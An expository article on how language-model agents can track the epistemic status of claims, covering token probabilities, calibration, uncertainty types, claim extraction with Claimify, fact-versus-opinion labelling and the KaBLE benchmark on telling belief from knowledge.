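# Facts, opinions and inferences in language-model agents, and whether models know what they do not know

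## Claims, confidence and language-model agents

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as words. It can search the web, query a database, send an email or cancel an order, and it often keeps notes from one session to the next. Its actions depend on claims, which are single statements that a reader can judge separately, such as "the invoice is unpaid" or "the customer prefers email". These claims may come from documents, the agent's own notes, the model's training or its reasoning a moment earlier, and a fair number of them will be wrong.

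Anyone who wants to check a language-model agent needs to ask about both the epistemic status of each claim and how likely it is to be true. Epistemic status covers what kind of claim it is, where it came from and how much support it has. A careful forecast and a careless observation can be equally likely to be right but still call for different treatment.

A language-model agent that handles purchasing for a small firm might read in a colleague's email that "the supplier will probably be late" but store "the supplier is late" in its notes. The next morning, it could retrieve that note and cancel the order.

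In writing the note, the agent turned a colleague's forecast into what looks like an observation of the present, with no author or date. It also raised the confidence of the claim by dropping "probably". Either error can occur alone. Writing "the supplier is probably late" loses only the forecast, and writing "the supplier will be late" loses only the doubt. If the goods do arrive late, the note will look right in hindsight, but it was false on the day the agent wrote it because the delivery date had not yet passed.

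### How a model produces text

Strictly speaking, a language model only takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the opening "so long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. A program then picks a token, for instance by a random draw in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program picked "all", the model now gives "the" a probability of .77.

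The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities along the way. For "all the" that is .44 × .77, or about .34. For tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ after a context $c$:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A language model answers questions by the same procedure. The training text contains many questions with their answers, so "Charles" has a high probability as the next token after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", and "Darwin" has a high probability after "Charles". Developers strengthen this pattern with further training on questions and instructions.

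The probability a language model gives to "Darwin" measures how likely that word is to come next in human text, which is different from the probability that Darwin wrote the book. The two often rise and fall together, because writers mostly get well-documented matters right. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the difference with three prompts. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model predicts which words are likely to follow in human text. It does the same after "Twinkle twinkle", where truth is irrelevant, and after a sentence about Frodo's return to the Shire, where the likely continuation is correct about an imaginary world. The probability alone does not distinguish these cases. A popular misconception can also have a high probability because many people have written it down.

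This point concerns only what the number measures, and it does not show that a language model has learned nothing about the world. Jurafsky and Martin argue that a model learns a great deal about the world by predicting words in a very large body of text. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, objects to readers who took his earlier paper as reductionist.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observe that token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the claim itself is in no doubt. They add that a person who thinks a vaccine is likely to work is confident about the vaccine, not about the string "vaccine".

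*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of a patient. Under one prompt, a model assigns the phrases probabilities of .45 and .15. Under another prompt with the same medical evidence, it assigns them .20 and .40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of the urgent meaning stays at .60. Adding up the probabilities of paraphrases therefore removes one source of confusion for short claims, though complicated claims have too many possible paraphrases to list, as Lin, Hilton and Evans note. The total is also only the probability that the model uses language about urgency. To estimate the probability that the patient's state is urgent, Dixon compares such totals with reference probabilities on other cases, which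 turns .60 into .51 in the example.

Longer texts add another complication, because a raw token probability mixes several kinds of uncertainty. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates uncertainty about which claim to make next, how to word it, and which piece of information to give. A model writing a biography may spread its probability evenly between starting with the birthplace and starting with the career, or between "born in" and "a native of". Only the third kind of uncertainty, such as between two towns as the birthplace, bears on accuracy.

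### The agent's loop

A model in this strict sense maps text to probabilities. Shanahan remarks that it does nothing until somebody embeds it in a larger system. People also call the larger system a "language model", which causes much confusion. Below, "model" means the component and "agent" means the whole program. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback from their environment.

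*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) divides the agent loop into perception, memory, reasoning, action and monitoring. Perception turns a web page or an email into tokens. Reasoning uses those tokens and memory to reach a decision, action carries it out, and monitoring compares the result with the expected one. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides memory into two parts, with names taken from cognitive science. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current decision, and long-term memory holds what it can retrieve later. The paper treats writing to long-term memory as one form of learning.

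Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$. The function $R$ fetches relevant records from the memory $M_t$, and the policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a language model with a prompt, combines them with the current goals $g_t$ to produce an action $a_t$. The environment returns feedback $o_t$ and perhaps a reward signal $r_t$. Then $U$ updates the memory by adding, merging, shortening or deleting records.

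In the supplier example, the mistake entered through $U$, when the agent shortened the email. It caused harm through $\pi_\theta$ a day later, when $R$ retrieved the shortened line and the model had nothing else to go on. Text in the context affects the next token whether it came from a tracking system, a colleague or the model's own earlier output, so a later step cannot recover a note's source unless the note records it. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps, since decisions determine what the agent records and the records shape later decisions. A single "probably" is also easy to lose, because repeated summarising drops rare details, as Du warns.

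The usual defence is to check claims against outside evidence. Anthropic stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call or code execution, and that errors can compound when an agent works autonomously. Here, checking the supplier's tracking page would have been enough, but the agent did not check it because the note was worded like an established fact and gave it no reason to doubt the claim.

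### Truth, support and confidence

An agent has to distinguish truth, support and confidence, even though people can use "it's true", "there's good evidence" and "I'm sure" interchangeably in ordinary speech. Truth depends on the claim and the world. The claim that a supplier is late is true if the delivery date has passed and the goods have not come, whatever anybody wrote. Support depends on the claim and the evidence at hand. Confidence is the number or phrase that whoever makes the claim uses to express how likely it is to be right.

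A claim's truth, the support for it and the confidence expressed in it can vary independently. A tracking page that shows the lorry on schedule gives good support to "the delivery will be on time", but the claim is false if the lorry breaks down an hour later. An agent with no information can guess "late" and be right. An agent can also add "certainly" to either claim, whatever its evidence.

Philosophers have long argued about how truth, belief and justification combine into knowledge, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language models. On a traditional account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. For example, Mary knows there are five oranges on the table because she counted them. The standard problem for this account is that a justified belief can be true by luck. Suppose John sees a dog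 in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is a sheep, hidden behind the dog, so John is confident and has a reason for his claim, but he is right by luck. An agent that relies on an outdated note is also right by luck if the note happens to match the current facts, and a test that scores only the final answer will not detect this.

The same distinctions affect the word "hallucination", which in this field means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. A lucky guess stated confidently is true but unsupported, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on whether the standard is truth or support.

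Confidence should follow the support for a claim and, over many claims, match the results. About 80% of claims made with 80% confidence should turn out true, a property called calibration. Because calibration is a property of a collection of claims, a single on-time delivery does not refute the colleague who wrote "probably late".

### Uncertainty that more information would remove

Suppose the agent had kept the doubt and recorded a 50% chance of delay. It still would not know what to do next, because a 50% chance can arise in very different ways. Perhaps the supplier already knows the answer and a phone call would settle it. Or perhaps everything depends on tomorrow's weather at a mountain pass. Researchers call the first kind *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more information can reduce, and the second *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise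 or ambiguity in the matter itself. (The word "epistemic" has a narrower sense here than in "epistemic status".)

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula. Let $\theta$ stand for one candidate model of the situation, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty that for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even chance). Then

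$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome $y$ given the input $x$. The first term on the right, which counts as aleatoric, is the average uncertainty within each candidate. The last term, which counts as epistemic, measures how much the candidates disagree. If every plausible candidate gives an even chance of delay, the sum is 1 = 1 + 0. If half the candidates assign delay a probability of 100% and the other half assign it 0%, the average forecast is again 50%, but the sum is 1 = 0 + 1. The confidence is the same in both cases, but the phone call is worth making only in the second.

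The formula is hard to apply to a deployed language model, which has one fixed set of parameters and so no rival candidates to disagree. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that the last term then vanishes, and the formula counts ignorance as irreducible noise. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe problems with the definitions themselves. If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two opposite candidates, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by disagreement, but almost zero when measured by the number of candidates left. The meaning of "irreducible" is also unclear, because if someone fits a straight line to curved data, more data will not remove the error but a better choice of curve will.

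Conversation also changes which uncertainty can be reduced. Suppose that a user writes "cancel the order" and two orders are open. More training data would not resolve this, so it is aleatoric on the classical view, but one question to the user resolves it. Conversely, a gap in knowledge becomes irreducible in practice when every search finds nothing. Uncertainty from unreliable tools is partly reducible, because an agent can repeat a query or check a second source. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two-way split does not suit agents, but abandoning the distinction would go too far, because it helps an agent choose what to do. As Lin, Lan and colleagues note, ambiguity in a request is a reason to ask, and a missing fact is a reason to look it up or hand the matter over. But the label should depend on what a given agent can still do, and how much effort that would take.

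### What "the model knows" can mean

In the loosest sense, a model knows something if it answers correctly. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) defines knowledge this way, saying that a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it fills in the corresponding blank correctly. This standard is easy to test, but it counts correct guesses as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues mention a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The model would meet the loose standard if the tester used only the first wording.

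A stricter use of "know" requires correct answers across wordings, and perhaps across the claim's consequences. It would be odd to say a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not place his home in Miami. How many consequences to require is a matter of choice. The strongest version in *Defining Knowledge* requires everything that follows logically from the claim, which no human could satisfy, while a more practical version requires only the relevant consequences. A model may also give a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence, so Fierro and colleagues count a claim as a model's belief only when its confidence is high relative to the alternatives, as when it favors Berlin over Hamburg and Munich as Germany's capital.

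Other researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. These may carry information that never reaches the output, so a model can in this sense "know" an answer that it gets wrong. This is a weak sense of knowing, since an outside observer may be able to extract information that the model itself does not use.

Last, a model may be able to report whether it has the answer. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish self-knowledge, which is recognizing what one does and does not know, from self-expression, which is faithfully putting what one knows into words. A model can lack either. It might answer every wording of a question correctly and still print "I am not sure" each time. It might also print "I am 90% sure" because people write such things in similar contexts. Lin, Hilton and Evans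 allow that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, without access to any state of its own.

Success in one of these senses is therefore weak evidence of success in the others, and a headline that models "know what they know" could refer to several of them. Before it answers, the purchasing agent has to decide whether to act on the note or phone the supplier. Being able to answer correctly when the question is worded differently doesn't help it decide. Either the agent must report its own ignorance in a usable form, or a program around it must be able to read the signal from its activations.

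## Sorting claims into facts, opinions and inferences

The colleague's email in the supplier example contained one claim, but most of what an agent reads contains dozens, and a single sentence can combine a report with a guess. Separating these claims, which researchers call claim extraction, has to come before classifying them. Much of the work on claim extraction is for fact-checking, where a program splits a long answer into claims, searches for evidence on each and gives each a verdict. If an extracted claim misstates its source sentence, the verdict will be about something the writer didn't write.

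### How Claimify takes a text apart

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that extracts claims through a series of prompts to a language model. It takes a question and its answer as input. Ordinary software splits the answer into sentences, and the model processes them one at a time, with the question and a few neighbouring sentences as context.

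In Claimify's selection stage, the model decides whether a sentence contains anything that can be checked against evidence, then keeps the sentence, drops it, or cuts it down to the checkable part. One answer in the test data described a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, and Claimify kept the figure but deleted "mind blowing". Another sentence listed human activities that threaten certain organisms, and Claimify kept the list but deleted a prediction that the organisms "may not survive much longer" without conservation. The model judges each sentence three times, and the sentence goes forward only if the model finds checkable content at least twice.

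The next step is disambiguation. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy the writer means and which year. Other sentences are ambiguous in their grammar. The model judges whether a group of readers with the same context would probably agree on one reading. If so, it rewrites the sentence to match. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. One discarded sentence began "According to CNN", praised solar power, and ended with a forecast that solar could dominate the American grid in as little as ten years. The forecast might have come from CNN or from the writer, so a guess could have credited CNN with a prediction it never made.

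In the last stage, decomposition, the model splits each remaining sentence into claims and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. In an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark words that the model added from the context. These words are less reliable than those in the original sentence.

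Splitting claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York divides into one claim per state, but that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". Splitting can also lose the link between the pieces. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) uses a language model to break claims into logical predicates, and one of its examples is a sumo wrestler who "committed match-fixing, ending his career in 2011". The four predicates cover his occupation, the match-fixing, and the start and end of his career. None of them includes the claim that match-fixing ended his career, so all four would still be true if he had fixed matches but retired because of a bad knee. The inferences in a text often depend on words such as "so" and "because", which are easy to lose when claims are split.

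### Testing the extracted claims

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other systems on 396 answers (6,490 sentences) that Microsoft Copilot had written from web searches. Every system ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o also did most of the judging, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

The first test was whether each claim follows from its source. For Claimify, 99.0% of claims did, compared with three rival extractors, VeriScore (99.2%), SAFE (96.6%) and DnD (89.1%). Claims that failed usually added outside knowledge or drew an unwarranted conclusion. For example, one claim placed critics of the Eiffel Tower at the 1889 World's Fair, when the source mentioned only that they disliked the tower.

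The next test measured coverage against human annotators, who marked 63% of the sentences in the final sample as containing a factual claim. Claimify agreed with them on 91.8% of sentences. DnD and SAFE have no instructions for sentences without factual claims and extracted something from nearly every sentence, so their accuracies of 63.7% and 65.0% are about what a program would get by marking every sentence as factual. VeriScore was right about 98% of the sentences it picked, but it missed about a third of the sentences the annotators had marked.

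Claimify's lead comes partly from how the comparison was designed. The annotators' guidelines and Claimify's selection prompt share many examples almost word for word, so Claimify used the annotators' definition of a factual claim while the other systems used their own. One author settled every disagreement between annotators outside the practice rounds. The score also leaves out sentences that Claimify discarded as ambiguous. The 91.8% is therefore good evidence that a model can follow a written definition, but much weaker evidence that this definition is the best one.

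The last test concerned missing context. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" sounds complete, but it omits that the source sentence was about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes regulating AI, which would refute a claim the source never made. People's judgments of whether a claim has "enough" context are subjective, so Metropolitansky and Larson generated a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both, and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of the other methods' claims. Chance differences in the search results must explain some of this, but one claim in nine is a high rate for a step that is easy to dismiss as minor.

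### What counts as checkable

Other teams draw the boundary in different places. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to attach a confidence level to each claim in a long answer, and they penalise answers whose claims are not verifiable enough. They judge verifiability with a prompt from FactBench, a benchmark of factual accuracy. Trinh and colleagues wrote their own prompt to filter out claims before searching for evidence.

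| Type of claim | Metropolitansky and Larson | Liu and Wang | Trinh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no condition | Drop as speculation | Not verifiable | Not verifiable |
| Forecast that the text attributes to someone | Keep as a claim about the forecaster | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| "If X happened, Y would follow" | No separate rule | Verifiable if the claim states the condition | Not verifiable |
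| Evaluative word | Cut the word and keep the rest | Acceptable if the context makes it measurable | Not verifiable if it expresses an opinion |

The clearest conflict is over conditionals. The FactBench prompt accepts the claim that the price of gold could drop if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, whereas Trinh and colleagues tell their model to reject hypothetical scenarios. The FactBench prompt requires only that a reader can judge the conditional for "logical consistency and plausibility", which is a much weaker requirement than evidence. If an agent stored both the gold claim and a delivery record as "verifiable", the label would not show that only the delivery record can be checked against evidence.

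How readers sort claims with evaluative words depends on how much meaning they are willing to fill in. The FactBench prompt accepts the claim that gold could become "more viable" for consumer electronics if it were cheaper, because viability there depends on cost. It rejects the claim that some obese people can be "healthy", because the claim does not define the word. A doctor could define it by blood pressure and blood sugar, and the claim would then pass.

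All three prompts would reject "the order will be late". This makes sense for a fact-checker who has to publish a verdict today, but the purchasing agent's decision depends on that forecast, and the agent can check it on a known date. Claimify keeps a forecast when the text attributes it to somebody. A sentence about economists who "anticipate the new regulation will immediately double production costs" passes unchanged, because what they anticipate is a matter of record, whatever happens to costs.

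### Content and origin

Sorting an agent's claims into "fact" and "opinion" is too coarse, and adding "inference" as a third option makes the scheme worse because inference is a way of arriving at a claim, not a kind of content. Facts and opinions do differ in content, since evidence can settle a factual claim but cannot by itself settle a judgement of value or taste. "The supplier's office is closed" is a factual claim whether a driver saw the locked door or a clerk inferred it from unanswered calls. Opinions can be inferences too, as when someone calls a supplier unreliable after a run of late deliveries. Anyone who has to pick one label for the clerk's claim will probably pick "fact", which omits that the claim was inferred without anyone seeing the door.

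The solution is to record these matters in four separate fields on each claim's label. The content field marks the claim as factual, opinion or unclear. The provenance field records who made the claim and where, and, if it was inferred, which other claims it rests on. The support field records the evidence at hand, and the date field records when the claim was made and what time it concerns. The label does not include confidence. Because the fields are separate, a claim can be both factual and inferred. Hindsight, a memory system for agents, instead divides its contents among four stores.

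Suppose that on 5 March 2026 the purchasing agent receives this report from a colleague called Marta:

> The tracking page shows that Halden shipped order 118 on 2 March. Nobody at Halden has answered the phone since, so the office must be closed. The order will probably miss the 10 March deadline. Halden is an unreliable supplier. We should find a second supplier before summer.

Her five sentences contain six claims. All date from 5 March, so the last column gives only the time each claim concerns.

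| Claim | Content | Provenance | Support | Time concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden shipped order 118 on 2 March [2026] | Factual | Marta, citing the tracking page | Tracking page, which the agent can open | 2 March |
| Nobody at [Halden] has answered the phone since [2 March] | Factual | Marta, source not given | Her word only | 2 to 5 March |
| [Halden's] office is closed | Factual | Marta's inference from the unanswered calls | Weak, since silence has other explanations | 5 March |
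| Order [118] will miss the 10 March deadline | Factual | Marta's forecast, reasoning not given | None stated | 10 March |
| Halden is an unreliable supplier | Unclear | Marta's judgement | None stated | No period given |
| [The firm] should find a second supplier before summer | Opinion | Marta's recommendation | None stated | Before summer 2026 |

The word "so" is now in the third claim's provenance. If somebody at Halden answers the phone on 6 March, the agent can find the claim based on Halden's silence and withdraw it. The fourth claim no longer includes "probably" because that word belongs with the confidence, which the agent also has to store.

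Claimify would keep the first two claims under its published rules and probably drop the other four as interpretation, speculation, opinion or advice. Those four include the forecast that the decision about the order depends on. An agent can use Claimify's method for splitting and clarifying sentences, but it should label the claims that a fact-checker would discard.

### Agreement between people and between models

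In language processing, subjectivity detection is the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones automatically. To score a program on this or on the closely related question of what is checkable, researchers need labels from people, and people disagree. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

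The three annotators in Metropolitansky and Larson's study all knew the field, and one was an author. Even with written guidelines, they reached an alpha of only 0.44 in their first practice round. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.54 in a second round, then 0.72 on the remaining answers. If 63% of sentences contain a factual claim, two labels drawn at random differ about 47% of the time, so an alpha of 0.72 means two trained people still disagreed on roughly 13% of sentences. Alpha was 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both annotators reported high confidence. The annotators could evidently tell which cases were hard, which is a good reason to let them record "unclear".

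A model's accuracy at classifying sentences depends on its instructions. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT, two systems that classify sentences without extracting claims, each matched the annotators on about 82% of sentences. Both found factual content in at least 40% of the sentences where the annotators had found none. They ran on the same GPT-4o model as Claimify, so the ten-point gap between them and Claimify comes from the prompts and procedure. An accuracy figure for a model therefore means little without the prompt used to get it.

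### Claims worded as opinions

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) shows especially clearly why the criteria need to be stated. The study used 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged, and asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to call each one true or false or to give no verdict. Every model did worse on the claims labelled factual than on those labelled opinion. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of all the claims. On the rest, it scored 64.8% for factual claims and 78.8% for opinions. The gap for the other four models ranged from 10 to 19 points.

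The study does not show that models are better at establishing the truth of opinions. Fact-checkers had already given a verdict on every claim in the set, so none was an opinion in the sense of a claim that evidence could not settle. Saju and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo label each claim by "how it is framed in the text". One "opinion" was that Bernie Sanders's health plan would let Republican governors take away Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Another was that the Brazilian politician João Doria would not have a 60% disapproval rating in São Paulo if he had kept his promise to stay on as mayor. Evidence bears on both, even though the first is a forecast about a policy and the second is a counterfactual.

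These older models did worse on flat assertions than on claims that sounded like somebody's view. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models judge by tone and plausibility more than by knowledge, and they recommend an experiment to test this, which could present the same claim in both styles. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the flat assertions did worse because they concerned more obscure matters, such as the retailer Alfamart's 6,000 coupons, which appear among the examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap persisted in a regression that also included a claim's age, language and verdict, but the reported predictors do not include obscurity.

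Saju and colleagues reviewed only 50 of the labels and accepted 48 (96%). With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. Reviewers who can see a label may also accept one they would not have chosen themselves. The 96% is therefore not comparable to the agreement between Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators, who labelled each sentence independently and answered a different question.

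### The line between fact and value

A more basic objection is that labels have no neutral line between fact and value to follow. Many words describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call these "thick" terms, and "cruel" is the standard example. Similarly, calling a supplier "unreliable" both describes its record and criticizes it. On this view, a rule about which words are measurable enough to count as factual already reflects somebody's values.

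Claimify's prompts give the objection some support. In one example, the selection prompt instructs the model to shorten John Smith's "a pivotal role" in a project to "a role". But in an example in the decomposition prompt, the list of verifiable claims includes that Smith's guidance was "pivotal" in a company's growth and that the company is "successful". The rise in alpha after discussion also fits the objection, since one would expect it if the annotators were learning a convention, and another team might have agreed equally well on a different one.

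But a label can be useful even if the line that defines it isn't neutral. An order is "late" if it arrives after the agreed date. People chose that date for their own reasons, but anyone can check whether the goods arrived by then. If Marta's firm decides to call a supplier unreliable when more than a fifth of its deliveries in a year miss their deadlines, her fourth sentence becomes a factual claim. The definition reflects what the firm cares about, but anyone can use the delivery records to check whether Halden meets it. The agent needs stated criteria and an "unclear" class for words that nobody has defined.

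This reply works well for an agent with a narrow job and one employer, but less well where people dispute the definition itself. Whoever decides what level of risk counts as "safe" has already settled part of the dispute, and the label "factual" makes that choice harder to notice. Storing the definition with the label makes the choice visible but does not resolve the dispute.

The "unclear" class has a drawback too, because an agent that puts every awkward claim there has sorted very little. Often the agent can attribute the claim instead. "Marta wrote on 5 March that Halden is unreliable" is factual whatever anyone thinks "unreliable" means. Metropolitansky and Larson require this in their prompt. If a text reports that John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the model must not extract "transparent communication is important". Their own evaluation tool made this mistake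 at least once, turning Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed into a plain statement about light. That was harmless, but the same mistake with Marta's claim would put her opinion into the agent's notes as a property of Halden. Attribution also shows only what she wrote, and it protects the agent only if the model can keep a speaker's belief separate from the facts, which the KaBLE benchmark tests.

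## Telling what a person believes from what is true

"Marta believes that Halden is late" is a claim about Marta, so it can be true even when a delivery record shows that Halden is not late. If the goods arrived an hour ago and nobody has told her, she is wrong about Halden, but the claim about her is still true.

"Know" works differently. If the goods have arrived, Marta does not know that Halden is late, however sure she feels. Linguists call such verbs *factive*: "Marta knows that Halden is late" can be true only if Halden is late. If $K_a\,p$ stands for "person $a$ knows that $p$" and $B_a\,p$ for "person $a$ believes that $p$", then

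$$K_a\,p \Rightarrow p, \qquad B_a\,p \not\Rightarrow p$$

Factivity means that a sentence like "Marta knows the order is late" is true only if the order is late. It does not make people who write "I know" more reliable. If Marta writes "I know the order is late" and is mistaken, her sentence is false, and an agent that reads it learns only what she believes.

In ordinary conversation, a speaker who chooses "thinks" over "knows" may be hinting that the belief is wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that both the models and people were more likely to report a false belief when the text used a verb like "thinks". The hint is often useful, but "thinks" does not logically imply that the belief is false.

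### The KaBLE benchmark

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), and their study of 24 models appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. KaBLE puts 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into each of 13 question templates, for a total of 13,000 questions. The answer key accounts for factivity, meaning that a person can know only what is true. If p is false, the correct answer to "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" is "No" or "Undeterminable". "I know that p. Is it true that p?" has no fixed answer when p is false, because the answer is "Yes" if the premise is accepted and "No" if p is checked against the facts.

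The belief-confirmation task reads "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The right answer is always "Yes". In one item, p is the claim that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis.

GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when p was true and 64.4% when p was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released before GPT-4o were on average 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. For GPT-4o and later models the figure was 34.3%, a small improvement.

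Models did much better when the believer was someone other than the user. On questions such as "Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p?", accuracy fell by 15.5% for the older models and only 1.6% for the newer ones when the belief was false. Swapping "Mary" for "I" leaves the logic unchanged, so the newer models cannot simply lack the idea that a person may believe something false. Something about the belief being the user's own causes their errors.

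Some press accounts reversed the finding. Scimex's summary in *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reported that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", but according to the press release printed underneath, the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. Dolan (2025) described the finding correctly in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*.

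James Zou, one of the study's authors, gives a more natural example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. Zou wanted the answer "10%", but he says ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth and asks for more context.

### How much depends on the verb

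People rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, so a model might reasonably interpret the KaBLE question as a clumsy way of asking "Am I right?" Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested a version of this idea on ten open-weight models. They kept KaBLE's 1,000 statements and replaced "believe" with each of 18 expressions, as in "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" Their main measure, the gap, is accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones.

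Averaged over the models, the gap was 28 points for "believe", but it ranged from −14.7 for "seriously doubt" to +49 for "am certain" and +50 for "vaguely remember". The figure for "vaguely remember" needs some caution because many linguists class "remember that" as factive too. On that view, nobody can remember something that never happened, so "No" is a defensible answer. The same argument doesn't apply to "am certain", because people are often certain of falsehoods.

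The user's stated confidence mattered only at its highest level. For the five largest models, accuracy on both true and false claims stayed at 73% or higher when the user was anywhere from "0% confident" to "80% confident". At "100% confident", accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on true claims hardly changed.

The gap reversed for "seriously doubt", where the models scored 54.4% on true claims and 69.1% on false ones. This suggests they were answering "Is the user right?", since doubting a true claim is a mistake. Had they been answering "Is X true?", they would have said yes to doubts about true claims and no to doubts about false ones, and so would still have scored higher on true claims.

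### Task confusion

Nguyen and Salim call this *task confusion*, meaning that the model can report the user's belief but checks the claim instead. Some of their evidence comes from the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. In one case, the user "supposed" that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B wrote that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, then answered "No" to a question about what the user supposed.

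Another language model sorted 9,000 such pieces of reasoning by their main strategy, and its labels matched the researchers' on 82.5% of a separate sample. About 43% of the reasoning was fact-checking. On false claims, answers that followed fact-checking were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim acknowledge that this is only a correlation, because a difficult prompt could cause both the fact-checking and the wrong answer.

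They therefore changed the instructions. One added sentence told the model that its job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief, not to check facts. Of two other versions, one required fact-checking and the other allowed it. The table gives the average accuracy on false claims, in percent.

| Expression | No added sentence | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking allowed | Fact-checking forbidden |
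|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

All three added sentences mention "the user's stated belief", so the "allowed" column is a rough control for the effect of reminding the model that the question is about a belief. For the positive belief verbs, that reminder raised accuracy by at most 8.5 points. Forbidding the check raised it by another 24 points. Requiring the check lowered accuracy, which is evidence against the view, suggested by the press summary, that models should correct users more.

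Individual models differed widely from these averages. With "believe" and no added sentence, Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 93% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a newer model, acknowledged only 33%. With a sentence added to forbid fact-checking, they acknowledged 100% and 96%. One sentence seems unlikely to supply a missing ability, which is the main reason to prefer confusion as the explanation.

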